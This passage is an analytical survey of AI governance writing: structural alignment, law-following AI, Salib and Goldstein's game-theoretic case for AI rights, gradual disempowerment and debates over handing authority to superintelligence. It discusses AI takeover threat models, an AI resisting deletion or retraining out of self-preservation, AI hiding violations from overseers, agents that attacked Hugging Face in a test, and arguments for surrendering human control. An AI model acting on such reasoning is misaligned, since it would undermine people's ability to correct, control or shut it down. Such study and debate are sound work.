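The driver's contract has two parties, but her driving affects many other people. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that asking whether an AI system is aligned makes little sense without asking whose interests it should serve. Misalignment can arise because the system has the wrong objective, because people can't see what it is doing, or because the people it affects want different things.

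Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. An AI system that plans the company's routes exactly as the managers want, and lets them inspect every decision, could still send trucks past a school at eight in the morning and leave drivers no time for lunch. Parents and drivers would then disagree with the managers that the system is aligned.

The problems can also make each other worse. LaCroix's example is predictive policing systems that rely on biased arrest records. The records are a poor stand-in for crime, and they hide what the police, the developers and the public don't know about one another. The communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the system. He concludes that the practical question is whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", and that institutions have to keep negotiating the answer.

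This account fits many present disputes, in which the system does roughly what its owner wants and other people object. It helps less if the system does what nobody wants. LaCroix says that AI systems have no inherent values, because people program their objectives. But training can give a model goals that nobody chose. A fair procedure for setting a model's objectives also achieves little if developers can't make the model pursue them.

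### AI systems that obey the law

One way to give weight to people outside the contract is to make AI systems obey the law as well as their users' instructions. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, such as criminal and constitutional law, even when the people they work for tell them to. The law would impose duties on the agents themselves, but it wouldn't have to give them rights or treat them as people.

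Suppose a company could save 100 by falsifying a customs form, at a 10% risk of a fine of 400. The expected fine is only 40, so it wouldn't deter the company, and a perfectly loyal AI agent would falsify the form. Human clerks sometimes refuse such orders because they have consciences and could go to prison themselves. O'Keefe and co-authors worry about AI "henchmen" that would never refuse. A law-following agent would help the company minimize its duty legally, but it wouldn't lie on the form.

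One advantage of the proposal is that a society has already argued over its laws and written many of them down. But laws have gaps, conflict with one another and differ between countries, and some are unjust. Many crimes also depend on what the offender intended, so courts would have to decide what it means for an AI agent to intend something. These difficulties seem manageable, since human employees face versions of most of them.

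The proposal doesn't solve the control problem, because it doesn't explain how to make a system care about the law. Developers would have to instil obedience to law through the same imperfect training they use for everything else. The proposal mainly helps by giving them a better target than obedience to the user. If the training fails, people would have to rely on punishment, which would do little to deter a system that expects its owner to delete it anyway.

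### Making peace pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein start from that last problem and suggest giving AI systems something to lose. Their argument doesn't depend on AI systems being conscious or deserving rights. It concerns systems with goals that conflict with people's, enough foresight to plan around what people will do, and roughly human-level power.

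Under current law, AI systems are property. If a company has a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40%, and could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, it has a strong reason to delete the old one. The old system can expect this, so it has a reason to resist. The company gets most of the benefit of the deletion, but everyone shares the risk of a conflict between them.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between people and AI, treating each side as a single player. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. The table gives the AI's payoff first, then the people's.

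| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people leave the AI alone, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. So it does better by attacking whatever people do, and the same is true for people. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for this result.

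A right not to be deleted could produce peace between people and an AI, but that peace would be fragile. Suppose people can exploit the AI but have to treat it better than before, so that when it obeys, the AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. It now prefers obeying to fighting, which would bring it 1,000, and people prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that amount could satisfy both sides, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement. The AI might also doubt that people would keep a promise that requires them to give up so much.

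Humans and AIs cannot rely on a peace treaty, because if one side destroyed the other, there would be no court left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein instead propose many small contracts, which courts could enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use for its own purposes. The AI would also need property rights, so that nobody could confiscate its earnings, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it or its property.

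In the model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get from a successful attack. Trade creates new value, so people don't have to give up anything overall to keep the peace. Once the AI has property and expects to earn more, the law can also punish it by taking some of that away. The AI would then have the same reason to obey the law as a firm that fears a fine.

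Salib and Goldstein cite studies of people and states as evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence concerns human beings, most of whom could not have destroyed their trading partners without significant loss to themselves.

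### How many trades peace requires

The figure of 1,667 trades assumes that a trade far in the future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just increase the number of trades required, but if future trades lose value too quickly, no number is enough. For example, if each trade is worth 0.1% less to a player than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is too little to make peace worth more than an attack. Peace is worth more only if the loss in value is below 0.06% per trade, a condition that might be easy to meet with millions of valuable trades a year.

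In the model, a player that attacks also loses what it has already earned. If attackers kept their earnings, only the loss of future trades would deter them. An AI that knew people would soon have nothing to sell might then attack once fewer than 1,667 trades remained. People who expected this might attack first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result requires trade to have no fixed end date.

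Even when peace is worth more than war, each side has to trust the other. If one side expects an attack, it does better to attack too, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Let *V* be the value of lasting peace to each side and *q* the chance that the other side is about to attack. Trading is worth (1 − *q*) × *V*, and attacking is worth (1 − *q*) × 5,000 + *q* × 1,000. The table shows how high *q* can be before attacking is worth more than trading, if both sides ignore discounting.

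| Trades each side expects | Value of peace (*V*) | Trading is the better choice while *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 91% |

In Salib and Goldstein's game, a one-in-500 suspicion is enough to start a war at 1,667 trades, but peace can survive a great deal of mistrust at 5,000. They recognise that both peace and war are stable outcomes. They think legal rights would help both sides settle on peace, because granting rights would signal that people mean to cooperate. This would work only if the AI believed that people wouldn't repeal those rights when it became convenient.

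### When one side could win outright

An AI that is sure to win a war against people has less reason to bargain with them. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 80% = 40% of the total to each side, so both would accept any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40%. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5%, fighting would be worth about 90% to it. It would then accept peace only if people kept less than a tenth of the total. If it could win for certain and without losses, it would want everything that already exists, and people could keep only what their trade with it adds.

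Trade might still be worthwhile even if the AI were better than people at every job. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of paid work. She saves $200 by paying an accountant $300 instead, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. An AI that was short of computer chips might similarly pay people to maintain its servers and use the chips for work it values more.

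Whether people would be safe depends on what the AI is short of. People don't need chips to live, but they do need energy, and they take up land. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. People would be safe only if their work were worth more to the AI than the resources that keep them alive.

The model also assumes that an attack ends all trade, but a conqueror can put the defeated to work, as in Hobbes's commonwealth founded on conquest. An AI strong enough to win easily might keep its human workers and stop paying them. Property rights would not protect people from this, because the AI would control whoever enforced those rights.

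Salib and Goldstein concede that rights cannot restrain an AI that could win a conflict with humans with almost no losses. They write that if the first AI systems people consider for rights are that powerful, "We are dead either way." They expect such power to be rare for some time, and think that when rights make any difference, granting them is much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it.

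Rights could still help a moderately powerful AI become unstoppable, since it could use its earnings to buy weapons, chips or influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private, and would let them keep their other rights only if they didn't build up the means to harm people. Someone would have to detect violations, and an AI system may be better at hiding them than people are at finding them. Salib and Goldstein point out that corporations already own property and make contracts. But a corporation acts through people, whom a court can question, fine or imprison.

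As a result, their proposal seems most useful for systems that are hard to control but still have much to lose from a fight. It might give such a system a reason to reveal that its goals differ from its owner's, if doing so no longer meant deletion. It offers no lasting protection to people who expect AI to keep growing stronger and their own work to lose its value.

### Treating AI as a normal technology

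The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that people will face such an opponent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades. A new AI method has to become a useful product, and then firms have to learn to use it and reorganise their work around it. Safety rules slow this down further in areas such as medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to give institutions time to adapt.

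Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on the distinction between intelligence and power discussed earlier. They expect people to keep control of AI with methods already used for other complex systems, such as audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs, and they think more and more human jobs will consist of this kind of work. They think a system that takes orders absurdly literally would fail at smaller tasks first, so they don't expect a firm to put it in charge of anything important.

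They therefore advise making society more resilient, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks, rather than restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies. Such restrictions would concentrate power, and a single failure could then do more damage. If AI were about to become uncontrollable, this advice would be dangerous because it would spread the technology more widely.

The argument about slow adoption is convincing for hospitals, courts and factories. It is weaker for AI companies, which can use a new system as soon as they build it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, so no industry had to adopt them first. Salib and Goldstein note that in April of that year, Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, that it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Holding the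 model back was an ordinary safety decision, like one a drug company might make, but Anthropic made it after the model existed.

An owner will lose trust in a system that fails at small tasks only if someone notices the failures, and Christiano warned that training may teach systems to hide them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on, and the experiments on fixing known faults give this view some support. Institutions usually improve by responding to failures, as aviation regulators do after a crash. They can do the same with AI if its failures are visible and limited, and if they have time to learn from one system before the next arrives.

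## The view that people can lose control without a revolt

Institutions learn from failures that people notice and complain about, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss of control that might involve no such failure. In this account, people replace one another with machines, usually for sensible reasons, until the economy, the state and culture no longer depend on people. AI systems don't have to disobey anyone or seek power for this to happen.

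### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that large institutions serve people fairly well, though not automatically. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to keep them running, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more, although it is harder to see because it has always been there.

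In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and wages have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century. Many strangers grow, ship and brew a customer's coffee because the customer can pay for it, usually with money from a job. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator needs officers who will obey him.

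Culture has also depended on people, because ideas could spread only through them. An idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on the harm it could do.

Cheap machine substitutes would weaken people's influence. If a delivery company's rivals replace their drivers with software that can work all night and avoid payroll tax by doing so, the company will have to do the same or lose business. Its drivers will then gain little by striking and have less money to spend as customers. AI systems can also write, recommend and summarise much of what people read, so an idea might spread because it suits those systems.

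Kulveit and colleagues give the mild example of Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Some models from other companies now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

Losses of control in one area can speed up losses in another. Firms that profit from automation can lobby against limits on it and advertise its benefits, as tobacco companies did for cigarettes. Weaker limits then make those firms richer.

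One of the two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues distinguish is *relative disempowerment*, in which people may be richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In a New York Times column, Ezra Klein asks whether Americans would press a button that made them rich and healthy but permanently handed world leadership to China. Anyone who hesitates to press it values control for reasons beyond the wealth it brings.

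Under *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to get necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. If human owners profit from this, a few people have gained power at the expense of the rest. Humanity as a whole loses out only if AI systems, or firms that no person really directs, come to control the resources.

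### Losing the skill to take over again

People may stop learning a skill before machines can replace it. If students expect software to plan delivery routes within five years, fewer will train as dispatchers, and delivery companies will have little reason to train new ones. The companies will then depend more on the software, even if it turns out worse than expected. Kulveit and colleagues call this *anticipatory disinvestment*.

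Losing a skill usually does little harm. Few drivers can shoe a horse, for example. The loss is more serious when people need the skill to check whatever replaced it. The delivery company might still require a person to approve every route, but after ten years that person may never have planned one. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that such oversight would be worth much. The overseers would know that they didn't understand the decisions, and their employer might replace them if they slowed things down by arguing.

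The same could happen to political judgment. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Sorota thinks democracies have accustomed people to this, because citizens vote every few years and leave daily decisions to officials. But citizens can still vote those officials out, and would need a comparable way to reject an AI system's advice.

### A state that lives on automated firms

Suppose a country produces goods worth 1,000 a year, with 600 going to wages and 400 to profits, a split similar to the American one. The government taxes both at 30%. Now suppose that over 20 years, machines take over most jobs, output triples, and total wages fall to 100.

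| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 100 |
| Profits | 400 | 2,900 |
| Tax revenue | 300 | 900 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 3% |
| Extra revenue if wages rise by 10% | 18 | 3 |
| Extra revenue if profits rise by 10% | 12 | 87 |

After automation, the government has three times as much money, and almost none of it comes from work. Suppose it can spend 15 on schools that would raise wages by 10%, or on power stations that would raise profits by 10%. Before automation, the schools would pay for themselves and the power stations wouldn't. After automation, the schools would bring in only 3 and the power stations 87. A finance minister who looked only at revenue would switch from schools to power stations without wishing anyone harm.

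Strikes become less effective too. If half the workforce had walked out before automation, the government would have lost 90 in tax on wages, and more as firms ran short of staff. After automation, it would lose 15 out of 900.

The government could share out the new wealth. If it paid households 500 a year, they would have 570 to spend, including their remaining wages after tax, up from 420. The government would still have 400 for everything else, up from 300. But leaving aside any income from shares, households would get 88% of their money from a payment that the government could cut, just as it was ceasing to depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this kind of redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state.

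Households would depend less on the government if most of them owned shares in the automated firms. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough to preserve power in a fast-growing economy. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite a strong start. Shareholders also need a government that will enforce their rights.

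Mowshowitz agrees with most of the argument but doubts that taxes are so important. He thinks the little influence ordinary people have comes from their ability to refuse work or rebel. Hobbes's sovereign was powerful only because other people obeyed, and police and soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd. A government with automated police would not need that obedience. On this view, a state could become less dependent on its citizens even if it still taxed their wages.

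### What oil states suggest

The closest existing comparison is the *rentier state*, which relies largely on income such as oil revenue, so it has less need to tax its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite research from the 1980s by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani on such states in the Arab world. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal.

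Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In 2001, Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil wealth went with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries with oil may have differed from the others to begin with. They followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for rising resource income to make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when governments captured profits that foreign companies had previously kept.

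Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still is. This gives some hope that established democracies could also survive large revenues from AI. But Norway still taxes wages and needs Norwegians to work as teachers, police officers and soldiers. Oil revenue replaces part of the taxes citizens pay, whereas AI might also replace much of the work they do for the state. The evidence from oil states could therefore understate the danger.

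### Ball's silent consensus

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, describes how people might start to lose control inside a firm. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay on OpenAI's website that gives his own views, he imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods. These systems outperform human competitors, even those who use AI. If human managers only slow the company down, they have a strong incentive to hand over control. If this happens throughout the economy, markets may come to serve machines as much as people, or more.

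The slow executive in Aguirre's example loses control because her company moves too fast for her to keep up, whereas the managers in Ball's example would give up control to keep pace with their rivals. But Ball's example assumes that human involvement only slows the company down, which may not be true.

Suppose a manager's check costs the delivery company 10 per contract and catches any mistake that would cost it 1,000. If the software makes such a mistake in 2% of contracts, the check saves 20 on average and is worth keeping. If better software reduces the rate to 0.5%, the check saves only 5, so a company under pressure will drop it. The company's calculation leaves out any harm to the public from people losing influence over the economy, because no single firm bears it. A law that raised the cost of an unsupervised mistake above 2,000 would make the check worthwhile again, but it would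 have to apply to the company's rivals too.

Ball uses "silent consensus" to mean the belief that human primacy will end. He finds this belief common in the technology industry, though people mostly whisper it or leave it unsaid. In the lecture on which he based the essay, he said they expect this because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he rejects the belief himself.

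At least one insider fits his description. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, said in November 2026, speaking for himself, that nearly everyone would very likely become permanently unemployable and have to live on welfare. According to Townhall's *An AI Researcher Predicts a Jobless Future and Total Welfare Dependence* (2026), Lin said that many at Anthropic share his view, but he also wants AI research to slow to a quarter of its current pace. A few such remarks can't show how common the belief is. If it is common, it may be partly self-fulfilling, since people rarely organise to prevent something they think is inevitable.

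Ball points out that anyone who held this belief five or ten years ago, and was told what AI can do today, would probably have expected far more unemployment than there is. He says he would change his mind if autonomous AI companies began to beat their human competitors, and he thinks people might then have to abandon many basic principles of liberalism. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI* argues that he never gives a convincing positive account of why humans should remain in charge.

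### Warnings, votes and past automation

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can drift away from human interests even while every AI system does what its user asks. An aligned system might try to help people keep control by warning the delivery company's managers that automation is eroding human influence. But if the managers then asked how to stay in business, the honest answer might be to automate, because the warning wouldn't stop their rivals from doing so.

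AI could help with that problem too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with the competition. They might negotiate agreements among millions of people that would otherwise take too long to reach. If these systems served the public as well as their owners, alignment could therefore do more to prevent disempowerment than Kulveit and colleagues' main reply implies.

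The economist Tyler Cowen raises another objection. Mowshowitz understands him to assume that people will own all AI systems and therefore control them. Mowshowitz answers that many owners will let their systems act independently, because owners who insist on directing them will lose to those who don't.

People could also vote to keep power, and many might want to. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, cites a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans, which found that they don't see Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia as desirable. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections might continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI systems to draft and explain laws, and voters might get most of their news through AI. A country that restricted AI could also fall behind countries that didn't, leaving the strongest economies where people have the least power. Ball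 (2026) opened *Introducing Intelligence Age*, which launched his team's blog, with Madison's question of whether "parchment barriers" are enough to stop the spread of power.

Many democracies protect pensioners well, partly because pensioners vote, even though they pay little tax on wages and rarely serve as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that institutions have stayed aligned with people only because the institutions needed them. But the example is only partly reassuring, because pensioners live among workers who care about them and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether that protection would last if almost everyone depended on the state.

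Townhall objects that people found new work after every earlier wave of automation and became better off. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to decide what to calculate. AI might do both, and might also do the new jobs that automation creates. This answer is convincing only if AI can eventually do nearly all work more cheaply than people. Past gains in living standards also don't rule out relative disempowerment, in which people become richer as they lose influence.

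If AI adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, voters would have time to act while governments still needed them. They would also need a plan, but Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible one for stopping the process. The researchers suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps.

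### Trends that would test the thesis

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the shares of GDP that go to labour and to AI, the number of major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much widely read or watched material AI produces. For politics, they would examine the complexity of laws and AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security forces.

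Low unemployment today is only weak evidence against the thesis. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while machines take over some tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over all of them. The years of rising wages would therefore look much the same whether or not a collapse was coming. It would be stronger evidence against the thesis if AI could do most work and labour's share of income still stayed near 60% for many years. The thesis would also be weaker if firms with human managers kept winning business from autonomous ones, or if countries enforced costly limits on AI without falling behind.

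Citizens might keep firm control of a government that no longer relied on taxing their wages, so a fall in labour's share would not confirm the thesis by itself. The evidence would be stronger if governments also spent less on education and overruled large majorities more often as the share of public revenue from wages fell. Researchers could compare countries that automate at different speeds to see whether those changes come first where that share falls fastest. But by the time the pattern was clear, voters in those countries might already have lost much of their power to reverse it.

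## The view that authority should pass to AI, and the case against it

Some people favor a partial *handover*, the voluntary transfer of decisions or authority from people to AI systems. The case for it is clearest if developers have solved the control problem. If an AI system pursues what is good for people and is better than they are at finding ways to achieve it, keeping people in charge seems to mean accepting worse decisions.

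### When refusing costs lives

Proponents start from self-driving cars, according to Mills's Axios report, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026). They say that once statistics show the software is safer than human drivers, people should drive far less or not at all. They would apply the same reasoning to curing diseases and preventing disasters.

Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, and software would kill 200 on the same roads. Then 800 more people die each year that humans keep driving. Many of the dead would be pedestrians and passengers, who gain nothing from a driver's freedom to make her own mistakes.

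Even a human check on the software can harm patients. Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients a year. Its doctors would choose the wrong treatment for 500 of them, and its software would choose the wrong one for 200. The hospital lets the software decide but gives the doctors a veto. They catch 50 of its 200 mistakes, but they also overrule it in 98 of the 9,800 cases where it was right. That leaves 248 patients with the wrong treatment, 48 more than if the doctors had no veto.

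The veto may still be worth keeping as insurance. Suppose that in a bad year a faulty update would make the software wrong about 5,000 patients, and that doctors with a veto would notice early and hold the number to 200. The veto would prevent 4,800 errors in a bad year and add 48 in a good one, so it would reduce errors on average if the chance of a bad year is above about 1%. The hospital can't easily rule that out from a good record, because even if the chance were 5% a year, it would have a 60% chance of ten good years in a row.

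### Advice, delegation and surrender

The hospital could consult the software and leave the decision to a doctor. It could delegate the decision, letting the software choose while managers review the results and keep the power to take the decision back. Or it could surrender the decision, so that nobody can take it back, perhaps because the law forbids it or because no doctor still knows how to make it.

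The figures above support delegation. The hospital can drop the veto on individual cases, spare those 48 patients, and still check the software's results every month and withdraw it if they are bad. To justify surrender, a proponent would have to show that people would use the power to withdraw AI so badly that they would be better off without it. A country might, for example, ban self-driving cars after one horrifying crash, even if the cars had saved hundreds of lives. Governments already limit their own power for a similar reason when they make central banks independent. Politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy in the short term even if this causes inflation. But legislatures can still change a central bank's mandate, so they have not surrendered their authority over it.

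Advice can turn into delegation without anyone deciding that it should. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost discusses a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. The court required warnings about the formula's limits and allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing, but not to let it determine the sentence. Rost thinks this works as long as judges can form their own view. If a formula were almost always right, few judges would overrule it, because doing so would look reckless.

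Delegation can turn into surrender in the same way. Rost describes legislatures that see an AI system do one job well and vote to give it another. Each vote is democratic, but together they may leave the legislature with little to decide. The loss of skills that Kulveit and colleagues describe has the same effect, because it leaves people with the formal right to take a job back but without the ability to do it.

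### Rule by the wise

The argument for handing authority to a wiser ruler is much older than computers. In the *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Plato compares a democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to navigate. He wanted philosophers to rule instead, after the city had selected them and trained them until they were 50. These guardians would own almost nothing, so they would have little to gain from corruption. Political theorists call rule by those who know best *guardianship*.

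The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than anyone could realistically have, and that no identifiable group had ever shown the necessary competence. Rost accepts that a superintelligence might have the knowledge, and says the case against guardianship would then have to rest on deeper grounds than human ignorance.

Dahl's doubt about virtue remains, because people would have to verify that the system had good motives before giving it power they could not take back. Perfect knowledge of the facts would also leave some political questions open. A system might predict exactly how many lives a lower speed limit would save and how many hours it would add to travel, but the town would still have to decide how to weigh the lives against the hours. The system could ask the residents and combine their answers, but then the residents would still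 be making the decision and the system would be carrying it out.

The philosopher David Estlund objects to inferring authority from knowledge, which he calls the *expert/boss fallacy*. A dietician may know better than her client what he should eat, but this gives her no right to lock his fridge. Estlund's objection is convincing where people mainly risk harm to themselves. It is less helpful for dangerous driving, which the state already has the authority to restrict. The question there is whether elected officials should keep the power to set the restrictions.

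Handing authority to AI is easier to justify under the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's *service conception*, which holds that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. A driver who wants to reach a hospital quickly should follow a police officer's diversion, even if she doesn't know which road is closed or understand the officer's reasoning. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimate AI authority, but only where people can still judge the authority's record. A superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it might be able to influence the statistics people used to judge it.

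Raz later added the condition that getting the decision right must matter more than deciding for oneself. That is plausibly true of choosing a drug dose but not of choosing a spouse. This explains why someone can welcome a machine's decision about the dose and resent its decision about the spouse, however good the machine is at both.

Another objection comes from Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. Suppose a manager can sack a driver on a whim but is too kind to do it. The driver keeps her job, but she watches what she says and laughs at his jokes. Pettit defines freedom as *non-domination*, which means that people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, whether or not that power is used. He would say that the manager dominates the driver. By this standard, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler dominates people if they have no effective way to contest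 its decisions.

Someone dying of a disease that only such a ruler could cure might reasonably accept domination in exchange for the cure. Pettit's theory doesn't show that freedom outweighs every other value. The theory also implies that if domination comes from uncontrolled power, a system that could overpower everyone dominates them even if it holds no office and gives no orders. Opponents of handover could overlook that refusing to give such a system authority would not be enough, and that people would also have to keep it under control or avoid building it.

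### Rost's test of superintelligent authority

Rost examines a handover in which a single system, far more capable than any person or institution, takes on a limited role, such as checking whether countries are complying with a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers. People can suspend or end the system's role, and it continues only if they vote to renew it at regular intervals. Rost assumes the system at least tries to do its job, so the problems he finds would arise even if alignment had largely succeeded.

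He judges this arrangement on six dimensions:

| Dimension | What it requires | What goes wrong | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | No human can follow the reasoning | New theory |
| Non-domination | Citizens can contest decisions | People can't override a much stronger agent in practice | New theory |
| Subsidiarity | Power stays at the lowest level that can do the job | The system does every job better, so its role keeps growing | Better design |
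| Institutional resilience | Failures stay contained | Everything depends on one system | Better design |
| Accountability | The system explains itself and faces sanctions | Overseers can't judge its explanations, and it may evade sanctions | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Nobody has shown how to guarantee this | Technical progress |

He calls the first four failures structural because they persist no matter how engineers build the system. He thinks ordinary institutional design could address two of them. An independent body could enforce fixed limits on the system's role, and several systems that check one another could replace the single system.

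Such limits are hard to enforce even among humans. National parliaments in the European Union can object that a proposed law should be left to them, and if they cast a third of the available votes, the European Commission has to review the proposal. Twelve parliaments reached that threshold in 2012, and the Commission withdrew its proposal. But it was free to keep the proposal, and said it withdrew it because governments didn't support it enough. A superintelligence would be harder to confine, since it could usually show that a larger role would produce better results.

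Rost thinks legitimacy and non-domination need new theory. The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if citizens can assess the reasons for it. A 200-page court judgment passes this test because a patient reader could follow it. COMPAS is opaque only because its owner keeps the formula secret. People might be unable to understand a superintelligence's reasoning even if they could see every step. Rost acknowledges that if better tools could make the reasoning understandable, this failure would be technical. The usual remedy for domination is to replace the officials or restrict their powers, but he doubts that this would work when the domination comes from an AI's greater ability.

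He also finds that safeguards that normally back one another up would fail together. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but its governors still have to answer questions from legislators, who can help replace them. If three independent checks each miss 10% of abuses, only one abuse in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three work only when overseers can understand what the agent is doing, they could all fail at once when overseers no longer can.

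His nearest precedent for a powerful agent that accepts correction is the Roman dictator, who received full authority in an emergency for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus ended a military crisis in 16 days and resigned at once. But Cincinnatus had to live among other Romans afterwards and could expect them to punish or despise him if he kept power. A superintelligence might have no such reason to step down.

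### Whether government requires comparable minds

Rost concludes that theories of government rely on *cognitive comparability*, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. He says that theorists have never stated or examined this assumption because it has always been true. That historical claim is overstated, since Hobbes explicitly based his argument on people's minds being roughly equal, and Plato designed his ideal city on the premise that they are unequal.

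A more serious problem is that part of the conclusion is true by definition. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough for the usual safeguards to work, so of course the safeguards fail when the gap is radical. The practical question is which systems would create such a gap, and in which jobs. Rost answers a related charge, that his test assumes its own result, by noting that existing institutions get mixed results and that central banks do fairly well on accountability. This shows that an institution can pass the test, but not how large a gap in intelligence would make one fail.

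People can often judge results without understanding how someone produced them. A farmer who can't follow a weather model still knows whether it rained. Conversely, voters find it hard to judge an economic policy, even when the ministers behind it are no cleverer than they are, because its effects are slow and have many causes. So the safeguards seem to depend more on whether people can check the outcome than on whether those in authority have minds comparable to theirs. Rost comes close to this view when he suggests confining a superintelligence to areas where people can assess its results. That would make its authority easier to justify, but it would do little about domination if the system could still take over everything else.

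### The dispute of November 2026

The leading AI companies began to argue publicly about handing control to AI in November 2026. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that early that month Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", and that this requirement should constrain AI progress. On 22 November, Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He also found it hard to imagine people keeping control if AI systems improved themselves without restraint, as Punto Informatico's *Dario Amodei* reports.

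Three days later, Mills reported that such remarks were aimed at a view common inside Anthropic. Unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions told her that a consensus had formed among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Ball said that this expectation, which he calls the silent consensus, is extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, though not everyone there thinks the handover would be good. Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control, and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

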